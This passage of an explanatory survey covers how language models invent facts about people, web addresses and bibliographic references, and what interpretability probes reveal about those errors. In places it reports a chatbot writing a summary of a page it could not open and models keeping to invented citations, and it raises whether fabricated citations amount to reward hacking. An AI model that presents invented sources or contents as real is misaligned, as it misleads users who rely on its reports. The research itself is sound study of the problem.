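Nobody examined ChatGPT's activations during Polanco's conversation or Hanff's, so any account of what happened inside it is an inference from other models. If ChatGPT worked at all like Claude 3.5 Haiku, both men were at risk of having it invent facts about them, because each had published enough for the model to recognise his name but not enough for it to answer every question about him.

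Suppose, as a simplification, that the "can't answer" features have a default activity of 1, that a name lowers this by an amount k that depends on how familiar the name is, and that the model declines to answer if more than 0.5 remains. A stranger's name has a k of 0, so the model declines. A sports star's name has a k of 1, so it answers. A journalist's name has a k of 0.6, which leaves 0.4, so the model answers about him too. Because k here depends on the name and not on the question, the model is as ready to answer a question about his death as one about his podcast.

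This would explain why ChatGPT answered, but not why it said that Polanco was dead. That detail may have come from elsewhere, perhaps because biographies often take the form of obituaries, as the Prospect columnist suggested. Once ChatGPT had mentioned the death, a question about its cause implied that it had happened. A model that tends to over-comply would accept that premise, and might just as readily apologise when the user said the opposite.

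ChatGPT's claim that nobody had disclosed the cause of death may have a similar origin. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in an early Gemma chat model that helped predict wrong answers, with an AUC of 0.73. The passages that activated it most were mainly news reports with missing information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. This is speculative, but if ChatGPT has a similar feature, its own uncertainty about the death could have led it to state as fact that the information was not public.

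None of this requires ChatGPT to have represented Polanco as dead. Its mostly accurate account of his career suggests that it represented him as a particular person, and its willingness to answer suggests that it correctly registered that it had facts about him. It could have done both with no record of whether he was alive. The two dates do not show whether it had a record of his death, because a model could have a mistaken record that someone is dead but no record of when they died. ChatGPT repeated that Polanco was dead when his colleagues asked again, but this could be because it had a mistaken record or because the biography made a death the most likely continuation each time.

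Researchers could distinguish these explanations by testing an open model on living people about whom it has only partial information, the kind of name that Ferrando and colleagues discarded. Before the model began each biography, they could apply a probe for whether the person is dead or alive, like the one Bai and colleagues trained. They could then check the probe's results for the people whom the biographies wrongly described as dead. If the probe had reliably classed them as alive, the error probably arose during writing. If it had classed them as dead, the error was present before the first word.

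## Web addresses that models recall and web addresses they invent

When a chatbot supplies a web address, it may have memorised the address, copied it from a search result or built it from the site's usual pattern for naming pages. A model that knows the pattern can produce an address it has never stored. Checking whether the link works is not enough to show where the address came from, because a guessed address can lead to a real page, and a correctly remembered one may lead to a page that no longer exists.

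### What training text keeps of a link

A hyperlink connects the visible text a reader clicks, the address that the linking page's code attaches to that text, and the page at that address. When the reader clicks, the browser requests the address, and the site returns either the page or an error code such as 404, which means it has no page there. The visible text can misdescribe the page, the address can contain a typo, and the page can change or vanish while the link stays the same.

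Most collections of web text for training come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Before training, developers extract the readable text from each page's HTML. This generally keeps a link's visible text and discards its address, so the training text may contain "her obituary is here" without the address that "here" linked to. Addresses remain mainly where someone typed them out, as in reference lists and forum posts, and in computer code, including HTML files.

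FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages used to train language models, stores each page's address in a separate field from its text. Models are ordinarily trained only on the text, so their training includes many addresses and many pages, but seldom an address together with the page it leads to.

### Addresses in front of documents

Some researchers have supplied that missing connection. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the name of the source site, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document for the first 90% of training. They left it out for the last 10%, so that the model would also work without it. Training minimised

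L = −Σ log p(x_t | c, x_1, …, x_(t−1))

where c is the site's name and x_t is the document's token at position t. The sum covers only the document's tokens. The model therefore learned to predict a text from its source, but this part of training did not teach it to produce addresses.

A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens did as well on ten standard tests as an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. To find out why, Gao and colleagues replaced the site's name with other labels. The table shows the average score on the ten tests.

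| Label before each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| Name of the site | 56.7 |
| Full address of the page | 56.8 |
| Only the ending, such as "org" | 56.2 |
| A random string for each site | 56.7 |
| A short topic written by another model | 56.6 |

The differences are small, and each score comes from a single training run. But the random strings worked as well as the real names, so the benefit did not depend on the words in an address. Gao and colleagues concluded that telling the model which documents belonged together was enough.

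The model trained with real names learned to associate particular sites with particular kinds of text. When the researchers put the name of a trivia site, factmonster.com, before questions from a common-sense test, the model's accuracy rose from 54.7% to 60.9%. With the name of the message board 4chan, it fell to 53.6%. Starting with Wikipedia's name made the model's freely generated text less toxic.

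Gao and colleagues trained a model with a web address before each document, then made up a suitable site name for each of the ten tests, such as factquizmaster.com for a science quiz. The invented names raised the model's average score from 56.7 to 57.2 but made almost no difference to an ordinary model. The model had never seen these names as sources, so they presumably influenced it through the words they contained. Its training would not have taught it that some addresses lead nowhere, because a document followed every address it saw.

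In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) examined which parts of an address matter. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on FineWeb-Edu, and a model given full addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. An earlier study, *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), found the same saving but no benefit from broad topic or quality labels. Fan and colleagues found that more detailed topic and quality labels do help.

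The ordinary model averaged 46.7 on nine tests, and the model trained with full web addresses averaged 47.7. Other models received only one part of each address during training. The model given the site name averaged 47.2, and the one given the part after it averaged 46.9. The model given the opening characters, which are nearly the same in every address, averaged 46.6, even though most of the full-address model's attention went to them.

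According to Fan and colleagues, the site's name in a web address usually indicates the page's format and quality, and the part after it usually indicates the topic. That second part is often a brief synopsis, and the model can copy words from it when it predicts the page. They also trained probes on the models' activations and found that training the models with addresses made it easier to decode a document's quality and which of 13 Guardian writers had written an article. These are properties of the text and its source, so the probes do not show whether the models represented an address as leading to a page.

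The method also has a drawback. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested it on artificial languages whose hidden structure the researchers knew. Putting labels before each text improved performance on tasks with long prompts but not on those with short ones, because the models became worse at inferring the hidden properties from a small amount of text. During training, a model can get the source from the label instead of inferring it from the document.

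### A summary written from an address

When ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, could not open Nilay Patel's article, it invented a summary. It may have relied on the link between the words in an address and the contents of the page. Willison describes this as a new twist on an older problem, in which ChatGPT made up a page's contents from its URL.

News sites often put words from the headline into the web address. A model that has learned how headlines relate to articles can write a plausible article from those words without opening the page. Nobody has established that GPT-4o's training included documents preceded by their addresses, but it could have learned the relation from ordinary headlines. Willison argues that ChatGPT should have said it could not access the page.

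A simple variation would help show what the model was relying on. Researchers could block the browsing tool and give the model two addresses for the same article, one containing the headline and one containing only a number. If the model invented a summary for the first but said it couldn't open the second, it was probably treating the words in the address as a substitute for the page. If it invented a summary for both, the behavior would need another explanation, such as a tendency to give users whatever they ask for.

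### Asking GPT-3 for Wikipedia pages

Models can also produce an address from a subject. In *Large Language Models are Built-in Autoregressive Search Engines*, Ziems, Yu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model without web access, questions from three standard collections. They asked which Wikipedia URLs would have the answer and supplied the beginning of a Wikipedia address for GPT-3 to continue. In the version reported here, the prompt also contained ten solved examples. A program then fetched the pages at the addresses GPT-3 produced.

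They measured recall at k, the share of questions for which at least one of the first k pages contained an accepted answer:

recall at k = (1/N) Σ 1[one of the first k pages for question i contains an answer]

The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of questions. The table compares GPT-3 with a Google search restricted to Wikipedia and with BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by the words they share with the question.

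| Method | WebQuestions | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, first page | 79.7% | 62.6% | 73.5% |
| Google, first page | 61.1% | 55.5% | 51.4% |
| BM25, first page | 49.5% | 47.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-3, ten pages | 89.9% | 83.9% | 86.8% |
| BM25, ten pages | 81.5% | 76.8% | 82.3% |

When GPT-3 listed ten addresses, more than 68% were valid, and the share was higher when it listed fewer. These results are impressive for a model not trained to find documents.

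Part of the advantage may come from the length of the pages. Those GPT-3 chose averaged about 10,000 words, compared with 644 for Wikipedia articles in general, and a long article is more likely to contain a given answer. When Ziems and colleagues cut the pages into short passages and ranked them with BM25, the top-ranked passage contained an answer for 22% to 49% of the questions, only about three percentage points more than with BM25 alone.

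GPT-3 also did many times better on questions about common subjects than on the rest. It might have memorised the addresses of popular articles, or it might have learned more about popular subjects, including their names.

### The naming rule

The address of a Wikipedia article contains the article's title, with underscores for spaces. A model that has learned this rule can turn the name of almost any well-known subject into a working address, even if that address was not in its training data.

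One example from the study shows the rule's strength and weakness. The model wrongly answered dolphins when asked directly which sea creatures form a group called a "smack". When it was asked for addresses instead, it first gave the article on jellyfish, the correct answer, and most of the others were for kinds of jellyfish. Nine of the ten addresses worked. The other ended in "Smack_(group)", which follows Wikipedia's practice of adding a word in brackets to distinguish articles with similar names, but Wikipedia had no such article.

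Another experiment gave GPT-3 the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article and had it write the article's address. Larger versions of the model did much better than smaller ones. But the opening of a Wikipedia article normally includes its title, so this too is mainly a test of finding the title and applying the rule that turns it into an address.

When Ziems and colleagues asked GPT-3 for the titles of Wikipedia pages instead of their addresses, recall at 1 fell significantly, although they give no figure. This seems to count against the explanation that the model only produces a title and converts it into an address, because asking for the title should then have worked at least as well.

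They suggest that the format of an address prompts the model for specific information in a specific form. This fits the naming rule, because the likely continuations of a Wikipedia address are article names, while a request for titles can also produce descriptive phrases, names of books and other things that are not articles. The result shows that GPT-3 had learned what usually follows the start of an address, but not that it had a record of individual pages.

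### Addresses that cannot be guessed

Addresses that can't be guessed from a page's content would be a better test of memory. The address of a YouTube video contains a string of letters and digits, and PubMed, the American index of medical research, gives each paper a number. A model without web access could supply the right string for a video only if it had memorised it.

Researchers also have to check that an address leads to the intended page. If a site identifies its pages by eight-digit numbers and uses half of the 100 million possible numbers, a random guess leads to some page half the time but to the intended page only once in 100 million tries. On such a site, researchers can learn almost nothing about what the model remembers from the share of its addresses that are valid.

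*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an early test of ChatGPT, in which Alkaissi and McFarlane asked it in 2023 for references on a medical topic. ChatGPT invented all five titles and gave them PubMed numbers that belonged to unrelated papers. When the researchers asked again, it repeated the titles with different years and different wrong numbers. DOIs, the codes that publishers assign to papers, are also hard to guess.

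The papers did not exist, so ChatGPT had no correct number to recall. It changed the number each time, which suggests that it had no fixed record to draw on, but a proper test would use real papers, from famous to obscure, and compare the model's accuracy on them with how often their numbers appear in its training text.

Models can learn opaque labels if developers train them to. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, random strings worked as labels for sites, although the model never had to produce them. Ziems and colleagues describe DSI, an earlier system that memorised a collection of documents and learned to answer a question with the identifier of a relevant one. Its developers tried several kinds of identifier, including some with no internal structure. So if a model failed with PubMed numbers, the failure would probably have more to do with what its training contained than with what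 models of this type can do.

Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that models without search produced valid URLs for medical questions only 40% to 70% of the time, according to Rao and colleagues. In a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder, 18% of ChatGPT's fabricated references included a hyperlink, compared with 5% of the real ones, so a link was not a sign that a reference was genuine.

### Invented and expired links in systems with search

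Most current chatbots can search the web, which should let them copy addresses instead of recalling them. Rao and colleagues tested how often the addresses still fail. Their main data were ten commercial systems' answers to 100 research questions in Chinese and English. They extracted every address and sorted the addresses in two steps.

The researchers sent a request to each address. If the site returned an error code or did not respond, they counted the address as non-resolving. They made an exception for code 403, which usually means that a site is blocking automated visitors. They then looked for a copy of each non-resolving address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They classed the address as stale if they found a copy, since the page had once existed, and as hallucinated if they did not.

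| System | Addresses | Hallucinated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 641 | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,735 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,433 | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,609 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% |
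| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% |

The hallucinated share of addresses ranged from 3% to 13%. The two deep research systems, which run many searches and write long reports, had a combined rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the other eight systems. But almost all of their hallucinated addresses came from Gemini's version, which cited about 113 addresses per question. OpenAI's version also cited many addresses but invented few. Rao and colleagues suggest that some systems blend patterns from several retrieved pages into a plausible new address, while others may be restricted to citing pages they have visited. They could not check this without access to the systems' internal design.

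The systems are now old, and the range leaves out some of the worst results. Rao and colleagues excluded some of the 23 systems in the original data, including three whose addresses all appeared to be hallucinated. They took this as a sign that those three had not really searched the web.

These figures do not measure what the models remember. A working address may have come from a search result or from memory, and a stale one from an outdated search index. Even a hallucinated address may be a garbled version of one the system found, so the same rate could result from poor recall or from copying errors.

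The four GPT systems with no stale addresses produced about 109 non-resolving addresses in total, none of which had an archived copy. More than half of the Claude models' non-resolving addresses did have one. If the GPT systems had taken their addresses from a search index, at least a few would probably have been for pages that had since disappeared. Rao and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with the models generating addresses without relying on search results.

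Rao and colleagues also collected 168,021 addresses from three newer models that answered questions written by experts in 32 fields. Of these addresses, 8.2% did not resolve, ranging from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in medicine. But they took the addresses from the search tools' records, not the text of the answers. The models may therefore have caused few of the failures, many of which could be pages that the search engines still listed after the pages no longer existed.

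### Links from search and links from memory

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) came closer to separating addresses that chatbots find by searching from those they recall. The study used 171,264 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, donated by 613 people. The records list both the search results that a chatbot received and the addresses that it cited, so the researchers attributed cited addresses that had not come from the search to the model's memory.

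Such addresses made up about 5% of those that ChatGPT and Claude cited and less than 1% of those that Grok cited. The researchers could not detect them in DeepSeek's records because of the records' format. The table shows the results of their tests on the addresses from ChatGPT and Claude. They used nearly the same method as Rao and colleagues but looked for archived copies only if a site reported that the page did not exist. They left other failures unclassified.

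| Source of the address | Number | Valid | Hallucinated | Stale | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, from search | 159,580 | 86.0% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 10.4% |
| ChatGPT, from memory | 8,930 | 88.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 9.5% |
| Claude, from search | 5,409 | 88.4% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 9.1% |
| Claude, from memory | 259 | 79.2% | 3.1% | 6.6% | 11.2% |

ChatGPT cannot have invented an address that its search tool returned, yet 2% of those addresses count as hallucinated, which makes them look less reliable than the ones it gave from memory. These must be real pages that disappeared before anyone archived them, or errors in the search results. The hallucination rates that Rao and colleagues found, especially those near 3%, may therefore include many pages that once existed. They call their estimates lower bounds, but this kind of error makes them too high.

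The high success rate from memory also does not show how well ChatGPT would do if it had to recall every address, because it could search for the harder ones instead. Wikipedia dominated the sites that ChatGPT cited without having found them in a search, so the naming rule could account for many of the working addresses. Amani and colleagues acknowledge that they can only approximate which citations come from memory, since they have no access to the models' training data. Some of the addresses could have been in the user's own messages, for instance.

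### What happens when a link fails a check

Rao and colleagues also wrote a small program that tests whether an address works and looks for an archived copy. They let three models use it while answering 435 of the expert questions. The models could check and replace their links over several rounds. The table shows the share of non-resolving addresses with and without the program.

| Model | Without checker | With checker | Average rounds |
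|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 4.1 |

The improvement is large, but its exact size is uncertain. A breakdown in the same paper lists 0.6% of GPT-5.1's addresses as stale and another 1.8% as probably hallucinated, a total of 2.4%, which does not match the figure reported for that model. The figures for the other two models do not match their breakdowns either. The checker also could not classify 10% to 20% of the addresses, although most addresses of this kind that were tested in a real browser belonged to working sites.

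Some of the improvement with the checker could come from counting the pages that the model chose to cite instead of everything its search returned. Without the checker, the addresses seem to have come from the search tools' records, which held about 46 per question for GPT-5.1 across the full set. With the checker, GPT-5.1 had about 11 per question.

A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, did worse in a preliminary experiment. It called the checker but kept proposing addresses that the checker had flagged. In its final answers, 7.5% of the addresses did not work, and 48 hallucinated ones persisted through as many as 14 rounds of correction.

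A model that replaces a flagged address treats the fact that it leads nowhere as a reason not to cite it. This is part of understanding what a link is for, and a model that had learned only how addresses look would lack that reason. But the experiment was set up to encourage this behaviour, and a few lines of ordinary code could delete every flagged address without representing web pages.

A better test would be whether the model changes anything besides the address. If a page never existed, the claim cannot have come from it, so the model should look for another source or withdraw the claim. It should also stop describing the page's contents. Rao and colleagues counted working addresses but did not report what happened to the claims.

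Rao and colleagues attribute GPT-5 nano's failure to poor use of tools. The model may have failed to carry over the checker's results from one round to the next, or found no better source. Choosing addresses because they fitted the text, regardless of whether they worked, would also explain its behaviour, but poor tool use is at least as likely. Researchers could ask the model directly whether a flagged address works. If it correctly answered that it doesn't and then cited the address anyway, the problem would resemble one that Phukan and colleagues found with deaths, where models could establish that someone had died and still recommended them for future work.

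A working link may still not let a reader check a claim, and testing only whether the address loads would miss this problem. Amani and colleagues split the chatbots' answers into individual claims and compared each one with the pages. The citations directly after a claim supported only 30% to 46% of all claims. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14% to 53% had support only in pages that the search returned but the answer did not cite. For up to 57% of citations in research that Rao and colleagues review, the model seemed to have written the claim from memory and then attached a page that matched it.

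## Signals inside a model when it fabricates a reference

A bibliographic reference directs the reader to a particular publication, much as a link directs the reader to a page. References are easier to study than links because researchers can check the title, authors and other parts separately against a catalogue. If a model's activations distinguished invented publications from real ones, the model might also represent whether a page exists.

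### Asking a model about its own references

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, looked for signals of fabrication by questioning models, without examining their activations. They asked six models, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2, for five existing references on each of 200 computer science topics. They searched the web for each exact title and counted the reference as invented if the search found nothing. The share of invented references ranged from 46.8% for GPT-4 to 76.7% for the middle-sized Llama 2.

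The researchers questioned each model about titles it had generated. They asked directly whether the reference existed, and scored it by the share of ten answers that were "yes". They also asked indirectly, by having the model name the authors in three separate sessions and then estimate how much the lists overlapped. In one example, a model answered that "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" existed but named entirely different authors in different sessions.

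They measured how well each score separated invented references from real ones by its AUC. Suppose there are m invented references and n real ones, and that a higher score s is meant to indicate an invented one. Then

AUC = (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[s(invented reference i) > s(real reference j)]

The AUC is the share of pairs of one invented and one real reference in which the invented one scores higher, with ties counted as half. If three invented references score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two real ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the invented one scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83.

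For GPT-4, the best direct question had an AUC of 0.887, compared with 0.878 for the indirect question. But the indirect question worked better than the direct ones for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that the models contain information that could help them avoid inventing references, so the problem may be partly in how they generate text. Rao and colleagues interpret the result the same way.

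But a model can be consistent about a book that does not exist. GPT-4 invented the title "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and attributed it all three times to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote a real book called "Introduction to Operations Research". The indirect question therefore measures how strongly the model associates a title with particular names, which usually, but not always, indicates that the work exists.

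### Which parts of a reference go wrong

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) examined invented references in much more detail in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*. They had nine models produce 108,000 references on 50 computer science topics, in eight citation styles and in lists of 5, 10 or 15. Each reference had five fields: title, authors, year, venue (the journal or conference) and DOI.

They checked the fields against OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. If a reference had a DOI, their program looked up the DOI. Otherwise it searched for the title and chose the closest of ten candidates. GPT-5.4-mini, a model with web search, reviewed the references that OpenAlex did not fully confirm. Two experts checked 200 of the final labels and agreed with 93% of them. The table shows how often each field was correct in lists of 15.

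| Model | Authors | Title | Year | Venue | DOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.1% | 40.2% | 40.6% | 38.6% | 53.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.1% | 29.1% | 27.4% | 23.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, base | 10.3% | 32.5% | 34.0% | 26.6% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-30B, chat | 9.1% | 34.4% | 33.8% | 25.9% | 20.2% |
| Moonlight-16B | 6.2% | 31.2% | 27.8% | 20.4% | 29.8% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.2% | 34.1% | 33.6% | 25.5% | 20.4% |
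| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 8B | 10.2% | 22.5% | 25.5% | 17.5% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 14B | 3.4% | 10.9% | 21.5% | 12.5% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 32B | 13.3% | 35.8% | 36.5% | 29.2% | 18.8% |

Every model made the most mistakes with authors. Citation style had almost no effect, but the first two references in a list were more accurate than the rest.

Qwen2.5-32B seems to have got the DOI right more often than the title. This is odd, because in the earlier studies that *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reviews, the title was the most accurate field and the DOI the least. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model had memorised an unusually large number of DOIs. The checking method may also be part of the explanation. If the program finds a record by its DOI, the DOI will match even if the record is for an unrelated paper.

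### Reading errors from the activations

Chen and colleagues then trained probes on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the most accurate of the nine models. They ran each finished reference back through the model, with tags marking the fields, and saved the activations at every token in each field. For each field and layer, a linear probe predicted whether that field was wrong. No topic appeared in both the training and test data.

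When the researchers tested a probe on the field it was trained on, its AUC was between 0.81 and 0.92, but on a different field it was between 0.46 and 0.59, which is close to guessing.

The probes' weak transfer between citation fields counts against a general signal that a work does not exist. An invented work has no correct title, authors or DOI, so a probe that detected non-existence from the author field should also help with titles. But the result partly depends on the model, as the probes transferred noticeably better in Mistral-Small-24B. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Holmes, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) also reports that probes trained to detect invented names, dates and citations could detect wrong answers to maths problems, which suggests a broader signal.

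The probes may also have failed to transfer because the fields contain different kinds of tokens. A probe that has learned which surnames tend to be wrong is no use on the digits of a DOI. The results by layer make this explanation more likely. The probes already did well at layers 2 to 4, where the model has done little to combine a token with its context. For the year field, the AUC peaked at 0.83 at layer 2 and then declined. The probe could have reached that score partly by learning that some years are correct more often than others.

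The AUC for authors rose from 0.892 at layer 8 to 0.935 at layer 46, so later processing seems to add something. But Chen and colleagues did not compare their probes with static word embeddings, so the probes do not yet pass the decoding test.

### Why the model writes the error anyway

The model writes the wrong authors even though its activations predict the error well, possibly because the signal comes too late. The probes received activations from the finished reference, including the wrong names. The signal that a name does not fit may appear only after the model has written the name and can no longer change it. Researchers could check this by applying a probe just before each field begins.

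The model may also have nothing better to write, because a signal that a name is wrong does not supply the right one. The task made it hard to decline, since Chen and colleagues required output in JSON, a structured data format, with a place for each field. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), which used a similar format, notes that it effectively prevented the model from answering "I don't know" and that such constraints encourage invented entries.

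The model also might not use the information at all. Chen and colleagues tried to rule this out by changing individual neurons.

### Changing the neurons behind each field

They measured how much each of the model's 1.77 million feed-forward neurons contributed to its layer's output, as in the work on H-Neurons, and averaged this over the tokens of a field. They then trained a classifier to predict errors in that field, with a penalty on its weights w:

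penalty = α [ r Σ|w_j| + ((1 − r)/2) Σ w_j² ], with r = 0.8

Here α sets the penalty's strength. The first sum pushes most weights to exactly zero, leaving a small set of neurons. The second makes the selection more stable when several neurons carry similar information. The researchers repeated the procedure on 20 random halves of the data and kept neurons that were selected more than 60% of the time and whose activity was associated with errors. This left 224 neurons for titles, 129 for years, 78 for authors, 51 for venues and 30 for DOIs. When they shuffled the labels, no neuron met these criteria.

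They then multiplied the activations of one field's neurons by a fixed factor while the model wrote new references. A factor of 0 suppresses the neurons and a factor of 4 amplifies them. The table shows the accuracy of the field whose neurons they changed. For the last column, they instead suppressed the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Field | No change | Suppressed | Amplified fourfold | Random neurons suppressed |
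|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 4.7% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 27.7% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 31.6% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 38.1% | 49.1% |

Amplifying the title neurons had the largest effect, but it also reduced accuracy to zero for authors and to 2.4% for DOIs. The output was still in the right format, so the model had not broken down completely, but its general recall of references had broken down. The experiment did not include amplifying random neurons for comparison. The DOI neurons had a more specific effect. Amplifying them made DOIs less accurate and the other four fields more accurate.

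The evidence from suppression is weaker. Each condition used two citation styles, ten topics and five references per list, or about 100 references, so the 6.5-point gain for titles amounts to about six references. If the references were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 5.7 percentage points, nearly as large as the gain. Years and venues were less accurate with suppression than without it.

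Suppressing the selected neurons looks better when compared with suppressing random ones, partly because suppressing random neurons did so much harm. Removing at most a few hundred random neurons out of 1.77 million lowered title accuracy by 16 points. That drop is surprisingly large, and accuracy may vary a lot in such small samples. Suppressing the selected neurons gave better results in four of the five fields, and venues were practically tied. The p-value was 0.062, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, but the test could not have produced a lower value with only four fields left after the tie. The test uses the direction and rank of the differences but not the number of references behind them.

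Even a reliable gain would be hard to interpret, because the model chose which works to list. Suppressing the neurons might have led it to list better-known papers without correcting any errors. Researchers could avoid this problem by giving the model a fixed set of titles and asking only for the authors. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they changed neurons in only one model and covered only computer science.

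### Familiar works and memorised text

A probe that separates correct references from wrong ones may be detecting how familiar a work is rather than whether it exists. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, checked 100 references from GPT-4.1 and found that accuracy rose with the logarithm of a paper's citation count. Above about 1,200 citations, the model reproduced references almost word for word. A probe could therefore do well by detecting famous works, memorised strings or unusual names.

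Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested a similar possibility with facts about people and other things. They had two open models complete sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", then divided the wrong answers into two groups by blocking attention from the name and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. In the first group, the name influences the answer, as when a model answers "Chicago" because it associates the city with Obama. In the second, the name has little influence, as when a model answers "Portland" for Brenda Johnston, about whom it has no information.

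The table shows how well three methods separated each kind of error from correct answers in Llama-3-8B, measured by AUC.

| Method | Errors without an association | Errors from an association |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views alone, with no information from inside the model, did nearly as well as the probes on the first kind of error. On the second kind, the probes did much worse and page views were useless. Cheang and colleagues concluded that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned about the subject, even if the answer is false. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) similarly reports that as the association between the names in a question and a wrong answer grew stronger, models became more confident and most detection methods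 fell to little better than guessing.

Cheang and colleagues did not test references, but GPT-4's attribution of an invented book to Hillier and Lieberman seems to come from an association. A fabricated reference that combines a plausible title with a leading researcher in the field may be as hard to detect as other errors that come from associations.

They also tried to train Llama to decline questions it would otherwise get wrong. With examples of errors that had no association behind them, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but also 29.5% of the questions it had been answering correctly. With examples of errors from associations, it declined only 33% of new questions of that kind. A model can learn to act on the signal, but it will still miss many of the errors that look like ordinary recall.

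### A test for existence

To separate existence from familiarity, researchers need references that are familiar but false, and others that are real but obscure.

| | The work exists | The work does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar text | A famous paper | A fictitious reference that many authors have copied |
| Unfamiliar text | A real paper that appears only rarely in the training text | A newly invented title in the same style |

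A probe for existence should separate real papers from fabricated ones, whether they seem familiar or obscure. A probe for familiarity would instead separate the familiar papers from the obscure ones. The real but obscure papers must have appeared in the training text, since a model cannot register that a paper exists if the text contains no trace of it.

*The mystery of the phantom reference* (Harzing, 2017) describes a well-known fictitious reference that could be used to test what a probe detects. The statistician Pieter Kroonenberg found it in a journal's guidelines for authors, where the publisher, Elsevier, had made up an article called "The art of writing a scientific article" to illustrate its reference format. The journal named in the reference did not exist either, yet Retraction Watch (2017) reported in *The “phantom reference”* that other authors had cited the article almost 400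 times. A model may well have memorised this reference, so a probe for memorised text would class it with the real ones, while a probe for existence should flag it as false.

Delta's *number of ghost references in scientific articles growing rapidly* describes an investigation of over 136,000 articles by researchers in the Netherlands. The share of articles that cited a non-existent publication rose from one in 1,400 in 2023 to one in 200 in 2026. Most of these references probably appear only once or twice, but they will have the same form as real ones in the training data of any model trained on the articles.

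Researchers can already make the unfamiliar items. *PhantomBench* (2026) combines words and word fragments from existing names and terms, then discards any combinations that appear in a very large collection of web text. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) uses invented statements that match the letter patterns of real ones, which would help rule out the possibility that a probe is only detecting unusual names. It also uses statements about fictional characters and places. A model may have memorised these statements even though they are not true of the real world.

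No published study seems to have made the full comparison with references, but some work from 2026 covers parts of it. Brzezinka compared famous people and cities with real but obscure ones. Simple measures of activation concentration separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.96 to 1.00, about as well as they separated famous names from invented ones. Since all the people and cities in the first comparison were real, the measures must have been detecting familiarity.

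Brzezinka's follow-up gave less clear results. In the Gemma-4 and Qwen3 models, the familiarity probes separated real names from invented ones, but their scores hardly rose with a name's popularity on Wikipedia (rank correlation at most 0.11). Fame alone would not produce that pattern, although differences in spelling might contribute.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) ran a controlled test on references themselves. It averaged the activations over each citation's tokens and kept the prompt that had produced the citation. Keeping the prompt is closer to ordinary use than Chen and colleagues' method of feeding in a finished reference. A probe distinguished fabricated citations from real ones within the domain it was trained on, but on a different task it did no better than a probe trained without labels.

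The control tested whether the probe was only detecting each item's difficulty. A stand-in for difficulty scored 0.504 at identifying fabricated citations, and a version predicted from the activations scored 0.522, both close to guessing. Difficulty therefore does not explain the probe's success, at least as measured there. Memorisation could still explain it, because a probe that detects memorised text would also separate real citations from newly invented ones.

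### False citations of real documents

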